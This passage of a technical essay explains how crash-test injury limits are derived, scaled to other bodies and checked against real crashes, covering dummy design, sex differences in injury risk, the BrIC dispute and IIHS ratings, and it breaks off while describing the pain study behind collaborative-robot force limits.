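NHTSA did not expect carmakers to do only the minimum, because most had kept their airbags strong enough to pass the old test after an easier one became available in 1997. A new test at 56 km/h with belted dummies would also discourage weak airbags. Given the remaining uncertainty, NHTSA preferred to protect the people whom airbags had been killing, partly because it feared that more such deaths would turn the public against airbags. Consumer groups correctly replied that nobody could enforce the carmakers' assurances, but the carmakers' record since 1997 was better evidence than those assurances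 of what they would do.

The estimate of lives lost therefore depended on a guess about how companies would behave. Carmakers noted that earlier analyses, which relied on similar guesses, had predicted 1,250 deaths from the easier 1997 test, and that these deaths had not occurred.

Cost-benefit analyses of Standard 208 have also included more than lives saved. For a rulemaking in 1983 and 1984, the Department of Transportation's *Final Regulatory Impact Analysis* considered insurance savings and costs to consumers as well as safety. In a review of all its vehicle safety standards from 1968 to 2019, NHTSA put the total cost at over $1 trillion and the benefits at $17.3 trillion, including avoided losses in quality of life. The standards as a whole were clearly worth having, but such totals cannot show whether 700 is a better HIC limit than 600 or 800.

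### Scientific findings or agreements about risk

These limits can be read as scientific findings with a safety margin, and NHTSA did sometimes refuse a request because the evidence was too weak. Carmakers wanted to allow a small woman's chest 73 g, based on her size alone, but the agency kept the limit at 60 g because older women have weaker bones. For a six-year-old, a scaling calculation gave a HIC of 723, but NHTSA kept the limit at 700 because it had no data showing that a child's head tolerates more than an adult's.

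The limits could also be agreements about acceptable risk, expressed in physical units. While considering test speeds, NHTSA asked for comments on a chest limit of 72 g instead of 60 g for unbelted tests between 40 and 48 km/h. Chest tolerance does not rise with crash speed, so the higher limit would only have made the test easier to pass. In 1972, the Sixth Circuit told the agency to revise the standard so that it would not eliminate convertibles and sports cars, because Congress wanted buyers to keep a wide choice of models.

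Experiments determined what to measure and narrowed the range of plausible limits, but NHTSA chose values within that range partly by looking at which cars could pass, what Canada did and what the crash-test dummy could record. The risk curves show that the limits are above the level at which serious injuries begin, so they don't include a safety margin. Kleinberger and colleagues describe the final step as a judgment about "a reasonable tolerance level for a given risk of injury", which means someone has to choose that risk before biomechanical data can be used to set a limit.

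Carmakers proposed the HIC limit of 700 and the 64 mm limit on chest compression, and they wanted a stricter thigh limit, so they did not always push for weaker ones. But everyone involved was choosing among risks in a violent crash, where avoiding death may mean accepting some injury. A HIC of 700 is therefore no guide to what people should accept from a machine that could move more slowly. The committee behind the collaborative-robot limits based them on pain instead of injury.

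## Whose bodies crash test dummies represent

A limit suits people whose bodies resemble the ones researchers measured, and it may be too lax or too strict for everyone else. The US limit on chest compression is 63 mm for a dummy the size of an average man. NHTSA's researchers scaled it down to 52 mm for a dummy the size of a small woman, whose chest is shallower. Pain limits for robots also depend on which volunteers took part in the tests.

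Regulators cannot crash-test a car for every type of body, so they use a few dummies to represent everyone. Where they have little injury data for one type of body, they calculate its injury limit from data on another type.

### The average man and the small woman

The Hybrid III mid-size male represents a man who is 175 cm (5 ft 9 in) tall and weighs 77 kg (170 lb), according to the podcast episode *America needs fat dummies* (2026). General Motors developed it in the 1970s to match the median American man, so engineers call it a 50th percentile dummy.

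The size of an average man depends on which men are in the average. When an international group chose a body size for WorldSID, a newer dummy for side impacts, it compared five ways of weighting the population data. According to *Anthropometry for WorldSID*, two gave smaller bodies than the Hybrid III family and two gave larger bodies. The group preferred the fifth, which left the mid-size man almost unchanged but made the small woman and the large man bigger.

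The small female Hybrid III dates to 1987, when, according to *Description and Performance of the Hybrid III Three-Year-Old, Six-Year-Old*, the US Centers for Disease Control hired Ohio State University to develop a small female dummy and a large male one. *Size, Weight and Biomechanical Impact Response Requirements* (1989) describes how engineers took the lengths and weights of the body segments from surveys of Americans, then calculated the other dimensions so that each segment had the same density as the existing male dummy's. They also scaled that dummy's impact responses to set requirements for the female head, neck, chest and knee. Humanetics, the manufacturer, still describes the dummy as a scaled-down male design on its product page, *Hybrid III 5th Female*.

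This method reproduces a small woman's size better than her shape. In the trade newsletter Dealership Guy's *Transportation Department debuts more accurate female crash test dummy* (2025), Chris O'Connor, the head of Humanetics, says that a woman's pelvis is more rounded than a man's and holds the seat belt differently.

The dummy is also much smaller than most women because it represents the 5th percentile. The table compares both dummies with the average sizes of 10,941 drivers in crashes, as reported in *BMI and Risk of Serious Upper Body Injury Following Motor Vehicle Crashes*.

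| | Height | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Small female dummy | 150 cm | 49 kg |
| Average woman driving | 164 cm | 68 kg |
| Mid-size male dummy | 175 cm | 77 kg |
| Average man driving | 179 cm | 85 kg |

In both height and weight, the average woman is closer to the male dummy than to the female one.

### Scaling a limit to another body

Scaling treats one body as a larger or smaller copy of another. Suppose two heads have the same shape and density, and the ratio of their lengths is $\lambda_L$. The force that tissue can withstand grows with its cross-section, or $\lambda_L^2$, while the mass grows with $\lambda_L^3$. A smaller head can therefore withstand a higher acceleration, in proportion to $1/\lambda_L$. The matching blow is also shorter, in proportion to $\lambda_L$. HIC multiplies the acceleration to the power 2.5 by the duration, so the limit changes by a factor of

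$$\lambda_{HIC} = \frac{\lambda_\sigma^{2.5}}{\lambda_L^{1.5}}$$

where $\lambda_\sigma$ is the ratio of the two tissues' strengths.

Eppinger and colleagues report that the carmakers' association used this formula to propose a HIC15 limit of 779 for the small female dummy, compared with 700 for the mid-size male. The small woman's head is 0.931 times as long as the man's. Nobody had data comparing the strength of women's and men's tissue, so the calculation in effect set $\lambda_\sigma$ to 1, which gives 700 / 0.931^1.5 = 779.

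The limit depends heavily on the assumption of equal strength. If the woman's tissue were 10% weaker, the formula would give a limit of 599. Tissue just over 4% weaker would be enough to cancel the advantage of her smaller head.

NHTSA kept the limit at 700 for both. It reasoned that the skulls used to develop HIC had come from men and women of various sizes, and that head size does not correlate well with body size. These are good reasons to doubt the higher limit of 779, even apart from the question of head strength. If a small woman's head is no tougher than a man's, that limit would allow about a 14% risk of an AIS 3+ head injury, compared with 11% at 700.

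For infants, the choice of assumption can change the answer almost tenfold. NHTSA and the carmakers tried four ways of scaling the older HIC36 limit of 1,000 to a one-year-old:

| What the calculation took into account | Limit for a one-year-old |
|---|---|
| Head size only | 1,344 |
| Size, and tendon strength as a stand-in for the joints between skull bones | 659 |
| Size, and tendon strength as a stand-in for brain tissue | 555 |
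| Size and the stiffness of skull bone | 138 |

The first result implies that a baby's head tolerates more than an adult's. The others rely on very little data. One of the few studies of young skull bone tested samples from fetuses and a single six-year-old.

NHTSA also simulated falls with simple computer models of heads and got a HIC15 of 200 to 300 for a one-year-old, while the carmakers' method gave 390. The agency called the two approaches roughly equivalent and proposed 390, although this was 30% above the top of the simulated range. The simulation was also uncertain, because its results depended heavily on a guess about how far an infant's skull can stretch before it breaks.

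### Injury differences in comparable crashes

If these dummies represent women poorly, women might be injured more often than men in similar crashes. Researchers usually express the difference as an odds ratio, which here is women's odds of injury divided by men's. The odds of an injury are the probability of having it divided by the probability of not having it. If 10% of men are injured in a certain type of crash, an odds ratio of 1.46 means that about 14% of women are.

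The broadest recent analysis, *Sex-Based Differences in Odds of Motor Vehicle Crash Injury Outcomes* (Craig, Atwood and colleagues, 2026), is by NHTSA researchers. They used US crash investigations from 2000 to 2022 and included everyone aged 13 or over, belted or not. They fitted 150 statistical models, one for each combination of 25 injury outcomes and six crash types. The models adjusted for up to 23 other factors, such as age, height, the change in speed and the relative weights of the vehicles.

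Women had higher odds of injury in 120 of the models, and the difference was statistically significant in 39. Men had significantly higher odds in none. Chance alone would produce about seven or eight significant results in 150 independent models, split between the sexes, so the overall pattern is hard to dismiss, even though the models overlap. The odds ratios for women compared with men depend on how severe the worst injury is:

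| Worst injury | Frontal crashes | Rollovers |
|---|---|---|
| AIS 2+ | 1.46 (significant) | 1.55 (significant) |
| AIS 3+ | 1.16 | 1.61 (significant) |
| AIS 4+ | 1.03 | 1.25 |
| Fatal | 0.82 | 1.05 |

In frontal crashes, women are clearly more likely than men to suffer moderate injuries, but not the most severe ones. A weakness of the study is that about 68% of the occupants' records were missing at least one relevant piece of information. The researchers filled the gaps with values from other occupants and repeated this ten times, which helps only if the missing values resemble the recorded ones.

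In the same data, NHTSA found that each older age group had a higher risk of moderate to severe and fatal injury than people aged 13 to 24 in every crash type except rollovers. People with a body mass index of at least 30 also often had a significantly higher risk, especially in frontal crashes. Neither the mid-size male nor the small female dummy represents an old or obese person.

### How much of the difference is due to the body

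Women and men tend to crash in different vehicles. IIHS's *Vehicle choice, crash differences help explain greater injury risks for women* (2021) reports that more than 20% of the men in its sample crashed in pickups, compared with less than 5% of the women. Men also drove heavier vehicles within each class. In rear and side impacts between two vehicles, men were more likely to be driving the striking vehicle, which is the safer one to be in.

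In the institute's raw comparison of front crashes, women were three times as likely as men to have a moderate injury and twice as likely to have a serious one. To separate the effect of the body from that of the vehicle, Brumbelow and Jermakian (2021), in *Injury risks and crashworthiness benefits for females and males*, studied belted drivers and limited or adjusted for differences between their crashes. Women's odds of an AIS 2+ injury were still 2.23 times men's. Their odds of an AIS 3+ injury outside the arms and legs were practically equal to men's, with an odds ratio of 0.98.

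The second figure offers limited reassurance because its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.56 to 1.7. The data are compatible with women having anywhere from 44% lower to 70% higher odds of a serious injury.

IIHS stressed vehicles and NHTSA stressed women's higher risk, but their studies agree on much. Both found that women suffer moderate injuries in frontal crashes more often than men, even after adjustment, and neither found a clear difference for serious injuries. Craig and colleagues cite an earlier study that found a larger gap. In that 2019 study, Forman and colleagues found that women had 2.4 times men's odds of an AIS 2+ injury, but they adjusted for fewer factors.

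*Female vs. male relative fatality risk in fatal motor vehicle crashes* (Abrams and Bass, 2024) accounts for differences between crashes by comparing drivers' deaths with those of front-seat passengers in the same car. In passenger cars, 25-year-old women were 20% more likely to die than men of the same age from 1975 to 2020, and 12% more likely from 2010 to 2020. For belted drivers in the later period with matched airbag deployment, the estimated difference was only 5%, with enough uncertainty that there may be no difference.

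Newer cars seem to have reduced the gap. NHTSA's *Progress with THOR-05F, WorldSID-05F, and Female Crash Safety Research* (2026) puts women's extra risk of death at 18.3% in vehicles from model years 1960 to 2009 and 6.3% in those from 2010 to 2020. For 2015 to 2020 models, NHTSA gives 2.9%. Designers have therefore been able to make cars much safer for women despite the faults of the existing dummies.

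The largest remaining difference is in the legs. Women's odds of a moderate foot or ankle injury in a frontal crash are 128% higher than men's. Some researchers attribute this to height, and *The biomechanics of lower limb injuries in frontal-impact road traffic collisions* cites several studies in which shorter people had more injuries below the knee. NHTSA found no significant link between height and 86% of the injuries it studied. But height and sex are closely related, so a model that includes both may miss the effect of either.

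US frontal limits cannot address this difference, whichever explanation is right, because they restrict only one leg load, the force along the thigh bone. A better female dummy would need sensors in the lower leg and limits on the loads they measure.

### THOR and the current rules

NHTSA intends to replace the small female Hybrid III with THOR-05F (THOR stands for Test device for Human Occupant Restraint). The dummy has more than 150 sensors, according to Consumer Reports, and its designers used data from women where they had it.

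Hutter, Moorhouse and colleagues (2026), in *NHTSA's THOR-05F Development Update*, scored how closely the responses of both small female dummies match those of human bodies. A lower score means a closer match, and the target is below 2.

| Body region | Hybrid III | THOR-05F |
|---|---|---|
| Head | 1.77 | 1.05 |
| Neck | 2.08 | 1.11 |
| Shoulder | 2.14 | 0.71 |
| Chest | 4.25 | 1.50 |
| Abdomen | 3.36 | 1.69 |
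| Legs | 2.35 | 1.22 |

The old dummy represents the body worst at the chest, where seat belts load it most directly. But the evidence on the new dummy is still limited. The team compared its upper chest with data from six small female cadavers, and its lower chest with responses scaled from data for average-sized men.

A lifelike chest is also difficult to make durable. In a rear-seat test at 56 km/h, the first version's ribs bent and data were lost. NHTSA redesigned the chest, repeated the test without major damage, and ran 570 further tests in four laboratories to check that different copies give consistent readings. Since the *Chrysler* ruling of 1972, dummies used in US safety standards have had to give such consistent readings.

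The US government released the design of the THOR-05F dummy in November 2025, which lets carmakers buy the dummy and experiment with it. No rule yet requires them to use it, despite the NBC News headline *Federal government to require car companies to use female crash test dummies*. The US Department of Transportation will consider using it only after publishing a final rule, and NBC expected it in new-car tests no earlier than 2027 or 2028. NHTSA is still developing the dummy's injury criteria.

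For now, the small female Hybrid III remains the regulated dummy. NHTSA's *Anthropomorphic Test Devices; HIII 5th Percentile Female Test Dummy; Incorporation by Reference* (2025) revised the dummy's chest jacket and spine box, because the jackets on sale did not match the specification and loose fasteners in the spine box had disturbed the readings.

US adoption of the male THOR has been slow too. In 2015 NHTSA planned to use it in the star ratings from model year 2019. The agency did not formally propose adding it to the regulations until 2023 and has not issued a final rule. Euro NCAP already uses it.

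### A dummy of an average-sized woman

European researchers have developed dummies that represent an average woman, mainly to study whiplash in rear impacts. In *Average female and male dummy responses in rear impact tests*, Svensson (2026) tested an average-sized female dummy and an average-sized male dummy in impacts at 16 km/h, using seats from a Saab 9-3 and an Audi A4. Records of real crashes showed significant differences in how well these two cars protected women's and men's necks.

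The two dummies moved noticeably differently, and Svensson concludes that a test with one sex cannot show how the other will respond. Two seats are too few to establish how common such differences are, but they show that the differences can occur at average sizes, which a test with a very small woman and an average man might miss. According to Svensson, regulations and consumer tests still use the average man to represent the average adult.

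NHTSA has not decided whether it needs an average-sized female dummy for frontal crashes. It plans more sled tests with cadavers of average-sized women, partly to find out.

### More dummies or computer models

The argument for more dummies is that carmakers have little incentive to protect body types that no test includes. An older or heavier dummy would give designers a reason to adjust belts and airbags for people who now have a higher risk of injury. But each new dummy takes years to develop and needs its own injury data. NHTSA began building THOR-05F prototypes in 2015 and still hasn't finished the criteria for them. Adding a dummy to the rules would also mean running more crash tests, or fewer with the existing dummies.

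Computer models of the human body can represent a far wider range of people than any set of physical dummies could. NHTSA has supported a model of an average-sized woman and used such models to study how differences among mid-sized women affect their risk of injury. In another project, researchers used CT scans to vary the shape of the ribcage and pelvis.

A human-body model can also be used to check a dummy. Dellicolli, Dix and colleagues simulated the IIHS side test with a small SUV, once with the existing small female side-impact dummy and once with a human-body model of the same size. The two generally agreed well, which is some support for the dummy. But both were in a simulated car, and a simulation can miss faults that a physical dummy in a real crash can reveal, such as a weld that fails or an airbag that catches on the trim.

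Both approaches are limited by the shortage of data on women's bodies. The average-sized female model still needs validation against cadaver tests, and NHTSA is collecting data from women over 60 with poor bone quality because it knows too little about how easily their ribs break.

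## Checking injury criteria against real crashes

Researchers check how well a dummy's readings predict injuries by comparing them with what happens to people in similar crashes on the road. A criterion might rank designs correctly, so that fewer people are injured in the car with the lower score. It might also give correct probabilities, so that when the predicted risk is 5%, about five people in a hundred are injured. And it might keep working after carmakers start designing cars to score well on it. Each of these properties needs separate evidence. For example, a criterion that overstated every risk tenfold could still rank two cars correctly.

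### From dummy readings to injury rates

Researchers calculate the criterion for each dummy in a set of laboratory crashes, use the risk curve to convert it to a probability of injury, and average the probabilities. They then find real crashes of the same type and similar severity, and calculate what share of the people in them had an injury of the stated AIS level.

Data on real crashes in the United States usually come from the National Automotive Sampling System (NASS), for which NHTSA's investigators visited crash sites, examined the vehicles and collected medical records. In *Comparison of HIC and BrIC Head Injury Risk* (2015), Mueller, MacAlister and colleagues used these records to check the frontal crash tests of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). Their study shows several ways such a comparison can go wrong.

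One difficulty is matching real crashes to laboratory tests of similar severity. A laboratory knows how fast its car was going, but crash investigators usually have to estimate the change in speed from the damage. Mueller and colleagues instead compared photographs of the damaged cars with photographs from the tests, and kept only crashes that looked at least as severe. A loose match can pair violent tests with mild crashes. Takhounts, Hasija and Craig, in *BrIC and Field Brain Injury Risk* (2019), criticize an earlier comparison in which about two thirds of the real crashes had a change in speed below 40 km/h, while the laboratory crashes had a change of 50 to 60 km/h.

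Sampling weights are another difficulty. NHTSA could investigate only a few thousand crashes a year, so it gave each one a weight for the number of similar crashes it represented. The 168 crashes in the IIHS comparison represented about 17,300. Seventeen of the 168 drivers, or 10%, had a head injury rated AIS 3+, but the weighted rate was 2.6%. One injured driver had a weight of 119 and accounted for more than a third of the estimated injuries in one crash type. Without that driver, the estimated rate for that type would drop from 4.6% to 3.0%.

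Belt use and posture also differ between laboratory tests and real crashes. Mueller and colleagues counted only belted drivers, since the test dummies wear belts, but they could not match how people sit. Some test procedures put the dummy's seat at the midpoint of its track. IIHS's *New Car Assessment Program; Request for Comments* (2016), a letter to NHTSA, reports that in a quarter of the vehicles the institute measured, this point was 48 to 89 mm further forward than an average-sized man would choose.

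### The dispute over BrIC

Mueller and colleagues used two kinds of test, both at 64 km/h. In the moderate overlap test, 40% of the car's width hits a deformable barrier, and in the small overlap test, 25% hits a rigid one. The table compares the average predicted risk of an AIS 3+ head injury with the rate in real crashes.

| | Moderate overlap | Small overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted from HIC | 4.1% | 2.5% |
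| Predicted from BrIC | 27% | 32% |
| Real crashes | 1.2% | 4.6% |

BrIC, the criterion for head rotation, gives predictions about 23 times too high for moderate overlap crashes and 7 times too high for small overlap ones. The true gap is probably larger, because 15 of the 17 injured drivers were in crashes more severe than the tests. HIC's predictions are much more accurate, although its developers based it on skull fractures.

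BrIC, however, correctly ranks the small overlap crash as the more dangerous of the two, while HIC ranks them in the wrong order. This is weak support for BrIC, because the field rates are based on 17 injured people and the two BrIC predictions are close together.

BrIC also changed little when carmakers redesigned their cars. In the 2013 Toyota RAV4, the dummy's head slid off the airbag and hit the dashboard. Toyota modified the car, and in the 2015 version this no longer happened. HIC fell from 283 to 163, but BrIC only from 0.60 to 0.57. In two other redesigned cars, HIC also changed a lot and BrIC only a little. The risk from rotation may have stayed the same. But the high BrIC values mostly occurred while the head was touching the airbag or moving freely, whereas at least 10 of the 17 injured drivers had probably hit something harder than an airbag.

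The dispute had practical consequences because NHTSA was planning to use BrIC in its star ratings. In its letter, IIHS urged the agency to leave BrIC out, arguing that it predicted injuries in circumstances where they were known not to occur.

Laituri, Henry and colleagues (2016), in *New Risk Curves for NHTSA's Brain Injury Criterion (BrIC)*, kept the BrIC formula but replaced its risk curves. They pooled 4,501 cases, only 63 of which involved a brain injury, from Navy volunteers, amateur boxers, professional football players, racing drivers and people who had fallen over. They compared both sets of curves with NASS injury rates for belted drivers in frontal crashes. Across 12 comparisons, NHTSA's curves overstated the NASS rate by an average of 9,378%, compared with 67% for the new curves.

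An average overstatement of 9,378% means the predictions averaged about 95 times the recorded rate, but an error of that size may not be typical. A few comparisons with very low real rates can dominate the average. For example, predicting 2% when the real rate is 0.01% is an overstatement of 19,900%. The new curves also have weaknesses, because they depend on only 63 injuries, the researchers had to approximate the AIS levels, and boxers and racing drivers are probably fitter than most motorists.

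The researchers also fitted curves for five other measures. Peak rotational acceleration matched the field data best, HIC came second and BrIC fifth. An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Field-based Assessments of Various AIS2+ Head Risk Curves for Frontal Impact* (Laituri, El-Jawahri and colleagues, 2015), compared four head-risk curves, and BrIC came last. A better curve may therefore not be enough to fix BrIC. The result for rotational acceleration is also hard to reconcile with the theory behind BrIC, because NHTSA's researchers had found no relation between peak rotational acceleration and heavy strain in their brain model.

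### NHTSA's response

Takhounts, Hasija and Craig replied that the critics had compared different crashes. NHTSA's own research tests struck cars at an angle of 20 to 30 degrees, while about half of real frontal crashes come from straight ahead. To measure the effect of the angle, they simulated a human body model in a mid-size car. For changes in speed of 50 to 60 km/h, they obtained these values:

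| Direction of the crash | Share of real crashes | Average BrIC |
|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 49% | 0.55 |
| 10° to either side | 35% | 0.54 to 0.61 |
| 20° to 40°, driver's side | 7% | 0.60 to 0.93 |
| 20° to 40°, passenger's side | 9% | 0.90 to 1.14 |

A simple average over all the angles gives a BrIC of 0.78 and a 24% risk of an AIS 3+ brain injury. Weighting each angle by its share of real crashes lowers the average BrIC to 0.605 and the risk to 3.40%, compared with a rate of 3.34% in the field data.

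The response is right that angle matters, but the close match is less impressive than it looks. The researchers averaged the BrIC values across angles and then used the risk curve once, on that average. Because risk rises steeply with BrIC, this understates the effect of crashes from the passenger's side, which are 9% of the total but should cause most of the injuries. Using the same curve to calculate the risk at each angle and then averaging the risks gives about 6%, nearly twice the field rate.

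The response also used a different risk curve from the one IIHS had criticized, so it does not defend that curve. NHTSA's researchers had published one set of curves based on the peak strain in the brain (MPS), which IIHS used, and another based on the share of the brain under heavy strain (CSDM), which the response used. At a BrIC of 0.605, the MPS curve gives a risk of about 22%, not 3.4%.

The argument about angles does not refute the IIHS comparison either, because that comparison matched crashes by their pattern of damage. Even on the more favourable curve, the average BrIC of 0.69 in the small overlap tests corresponds to an injury risk of about 12%, compared with 4.6% in real crashes.

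Later work mostly supports the critics. Prasad, Barbat and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Brain Rotational Injury Criteria (BrIC) in vehicle frontal crashes*, ran 160 simulations with a newer brain model. In ordinary frontal crash tests, brain strain was similar to that of football players who had escaped injury, while in angled crashes it was similar to that of players with mild brain injuries. Yet the BrIC curves predicted severe to fatal injuries in several of these conditions.

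Replacing BrIC does not remove the overprediction. *Brain injury metrics and their risk functions in frontal automotive collisions* (Sato, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents new risk curves based on a database of concussions and severe brain injuries. These curves also overpredicted injuries in most types of frontal crash, with the largest errors in angled ones. Researchers can now rule out the highest BrIC predictions, but they still lack a rotational criterion whose injury probabilities match the field data across crash types.

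### Crash ratings and death rates

Consumer ratings are meant to show only that a car rated "good" protects people better than one rated "poor". Researchers can test this by comparing death rates. The simplest rate is deaths per registered vehicle, but it can make a car look protective just because it rarely crashes. Using deaths per police-reported crash avoids this problem. Researchers can also study collisions between two rated cars, so that the drivers they compare were in the same crash.

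The IIHS ratings run from good through acceptable and marginal to poor. The institute's studies of them found these differences in drivers' risk of death:

| Test | Real crashes studied | Good compared with poor |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate overlap | Head-on, between rated cars | 74% lower |
| Moderate overlap | All two-vehicle crashes between similar cars | 34% lower, not significant |
| Side | Struck on the driver's side | 70% lower |
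| Small overlap | All frontal crashes | 12% lower |

The moderate overlap figures are from *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates* (2005). The result for head-on crashes is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 28% to 91%. For the small overlap test, *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* (Teoh and Monfort, 2023) adjusted for the driver's age and sex, the vehicle's type and weight, and the number of vehicles in the crash. The effect is smaller partly because the study included every frontal crash. According to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits*, small overlap crashes made up only about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers of cars with good moderate overlap ratings.

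The side-impact study is the most informative about why ratings work. *IIHS Side Crash Test Ratings and Occupant Death Risk in Real-World Crashes* (Teoh and Lund, 2011) compared models that all had head and torso airbags. Among drivers in reported driver's-side crashes, 92 per 100,000 died in good-rated cars and 347 per 100,000 in poor-rated cars. Adjusting for the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's type and weight hardly changed the difference.

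The researchers then looked at each part of the rating separately. Cars with better dummy readings for the torso had lower death rates. But when all the parts were in one statistical model, the only significant predictor was the structure rating, which measures how far the pillar between the doors ends up inside the cabin. Stronger cabins probably improved both the dummy readings and the survival rates. The researchers could not properly test the head and neck readings, because all but two of the car models had a good score for them.

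So a rating can rank cars well even if its injury criteria contribute little. The 70% reduction is good evidence for the side test as a whole, which includes measurements of the wrecked car, but it does not validate any particular formula for head or chest injury.

The individual measurements have some separate support. Teoh and Arbelaez (2022) examined deaths up to 2016 in *The association between data collected in IIHS side crash tests* and found that every measurement they studied was related to drivers' risk of death. Ten centimetres less intrusion at the pillar was associated with a 30% lower risk. The relationship held even though, for most measurements, at least three quarters of the vehicles were already in the good range.

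Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026), in *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program*, turned such differences into a total. Let $E$ be the fraction by which a good rating lowers the death rate, and suppose the share of cars rated good has risen from $G_0$ to $G_1$. If $F$ people died in a given year, the number of additional deaths without that rise would have been

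$$\frac{F\,E\,(G_1-G_0)}{1-E\,G_1}$$

For belted people in side crashes, $E$ is 0.47. If 1,000 of them died in a year when the share had risen from 20% to 80%, the formula gives about 450 lives saved. The researchers estimate that improved ratings saved 48,352 lives across all the tests from 1999 to 2024.

This total is less certain than the comparisons behind it. The researchers, who work for IIHS, did not adjust for the driver's age or the vehicle's weight, though their values of $E$ are mostly close to those of studies that did. They selected cars by safety equipment to separate the tests' effect from that of other advances. But the formula counts the whole rise in good ratings as an effect of the tests, and carmakers would surely have introduced some of the well-rated designs anyway.

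### Hitting the other side of the car

When IIHS introduced the small overlap test in 2012, it crashed only the driver's side, because every car has a driver. By 2016, 13 carmakers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles in response, and nearly three quarters of those vehicles then earned a good rating.

Mueller and Nolan (2016), in *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses*, tested whether the improvements extended to the passenger. They took seven small sport utility vehicles with good driver's-side ratings and ran the same test on the passenger's side. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) gives the provisional ratings:

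| Vehicle | Driver's side | Passenger's side |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Good |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Good | Acceptable |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Good | Acceptable |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Good | Acceptable |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Good | Marginal |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Good | Marginal |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Good | Poor |

Toyota had modified the RAV4 after its poor result in 2013. The greatest intrusion into its cabin was 33 cm more on the passenger's side than on the driver's side, and the passenger's door came open. The difference in the Rogue was 25 cm, and the pillar that holds the front door tore off. With the bumper covers removed, engineers could see that these two cars had different structures on the left and right. The Forester and CX-5 looked symmetrical but also had much more intrusion on the passenger's side. IIHS thinks their makers had probably used stronger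 or thicker material on the driver's side only.

Some of the differences have ordinary explanations. The supports for the steering wheel and pedals brace the driver's side of any car, and the small differences in the Tucson and CR-V could be normal variation between tests. The Encore's structure performed almost identically on both sides, and it lost its good rating because the dummy's head slid between two airbags.

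But a second set of tests makes it likely that Toyota designed the RAV4 to the small overlap test. IIHS also ran its moderate overlap test on the passenger's side of the RAV4 and the CR-V, and both would have earned a good rating. Countries that drive on the left run that test on the other side of the car, so a carmaker that sells worldwide has a reason to strengthen both sides. At the time, only IIHS ran the small overlap test, so carmakers had no such reason to strengthen both sides for it.

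This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people aim for it. The carmakers had not cheated. David Zuby, then the institute's chief research officer, said it had encouraged them to improve the driver's side first if that let them change more vehicles sooner. The lower death rate in good-rated cars suggests that drivers did benefit. The rating remained accurate for the side that IIHS tested, but buyers could no longer assume that it applied to front-seat passengers, more than 1,600 of whom died in frontal crashes in 2014.

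IIHS's letter to NHTSA describes a case in which adapting a car to the test helped no one. If the procedure puts the dummy's seat at the midpoint of its track, a carmaker can improve the result by changing the track to move the midpoint, even if no driver sits at the new midpoint. Since 2003, IIHS has positioned its dummies according to where people actually sit.

In 2017 IIHS added a passenger-side test to its programme. Schumacher and colleagues estimate that a good rating in that test is associated with a 3% lower death rate for belted people and a 16% lower rate for unbelted people, but no study has yet adjusted these figures for differences between drivers and cars.

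A rating can also become less useful when most cars do well on it. In the side test, 17% of the vehicles earned a good rating in 2003, and every vehicle tested in 2010 did. In 2015, NHTSA was concerned that so many cars had four or five stars in its own programme that buyers could hardly tell which were exceptionally safe. Teoh and Arbelaez found that the underlying measurements still contained useful information, so an agency in this position can raise the standard without inventing a new criterion. IIHS has since replaced its original side and moderate overlap tests with updated versions.

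## How pain tests on volunteers became force limits for robots

The limits for collaborative robots concern the onset of pain, a milder harm than the injuries in car crashes. Researchers can cause such pain in volunteers at little risk, whereas they can compare a crash criterion with real injuries only after people have been hurt on the road. In 2016 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published limits on the force and pressure (force per unit of area) of contact for 29 places on the body, in the technical specification ISO/TS 15066. The pressure limits come from a pain study at the University of Mainz in Germany. The force limits come from older literature on injuries, although the specification treats both as limits for pain.

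### The insurers' recommendations

Factories traditionally kept robots behind fences. *Kollaborierende Roboter* ("Collaborating Robots"), the final report of the Mainz study (Muttray, Melia and colleagues, 2014), notes that fencing them off also caused accidents, partly because workers who could not see the process tampered with the safety devices. But without a fence, a robot arm may occasionally bump into someone or trap a hand, so its designers need to know how much force to allow.

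In 2009, the German accident insurers (DGUV) recommended provisional limits for contact between robots and people. Their research institute, IFA, derived the limits by searching the literature and databases for injuries from mechanical loads, according to its *Medical/biomechanical requirements*. Under these recommendations, a contact could strain the skin and muscle, and therefore leave a bruise, but could not cause deep, bleeding wounds, fractures or lasting damage to the skeleton. Muttray and colleagues considered the values only a rough guide, because researchers knew little about how such contacts affect people.

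DGUV then commissioned the Mainz study. In an earlier literature review, the same group had found no systematic, standardized measurements of when pressure begins to hurt.

### One hundred volunteers and a plunger

The researchers chose the 29 sites together with robotics experts from the German standards committee. They left out the eyes and larynx because pressing on them was too dangerous, women's breasts because they were too sensitive, and the feet because factory workers wear safety shoes.

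The 100 volunteers, 57 men and 43 women, were healthy adults aged 18 to 66, with a median age of 31.5. Forty worked in metal processing, and the others were students and staff of the university and people they knew. The researchers excluded anyone who was pregnant, took painkillers or blood thinners, or had a heart condition, a bleeding disorder, chronic pain or a disease that could affect the nerves.

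During a test, a support held the volunteer's body part still while a machine pressed a square plunger against the skin. The plunger was 14 mm wide, with rounded edges and corners and a surface of about 1.9 cm². The force rose by 5 N per second at most sites, but by only 2 N per second at the temple, the chewing muscle and the neck muscle. Volunteers pressed a button when the feeling of pressure turned into barely noticeable pain. The plunger then withdrew, and a researcher inspected the skin.

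Everyone went through three rounds, usually spread over two days, which came to 87 measurements for each man and 84 for each woman.

The researchers also measured pressure, because the plunger did not press evenly. On soft tissue, most of the force passed through its corners and edges, and some volunteers could feel that the pain came from the spots with the highest pressure. In early trials, the researchers placed a loose pressure-sensitive film on a round plunger, but the film creased. The creases felt sharp, so the volunteers reported pain too soon. For the main study, the researchers glued a film with 184 tiny sensors to the square plunger. This film had no sensors at the corners, so the pressure limits depend partly on corner pressures that they estimated from nearby readings.

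### Differences between people and sites

The force at which pain began varied greatly. The table uses each volunteer's average over the three rounds.

| Site | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
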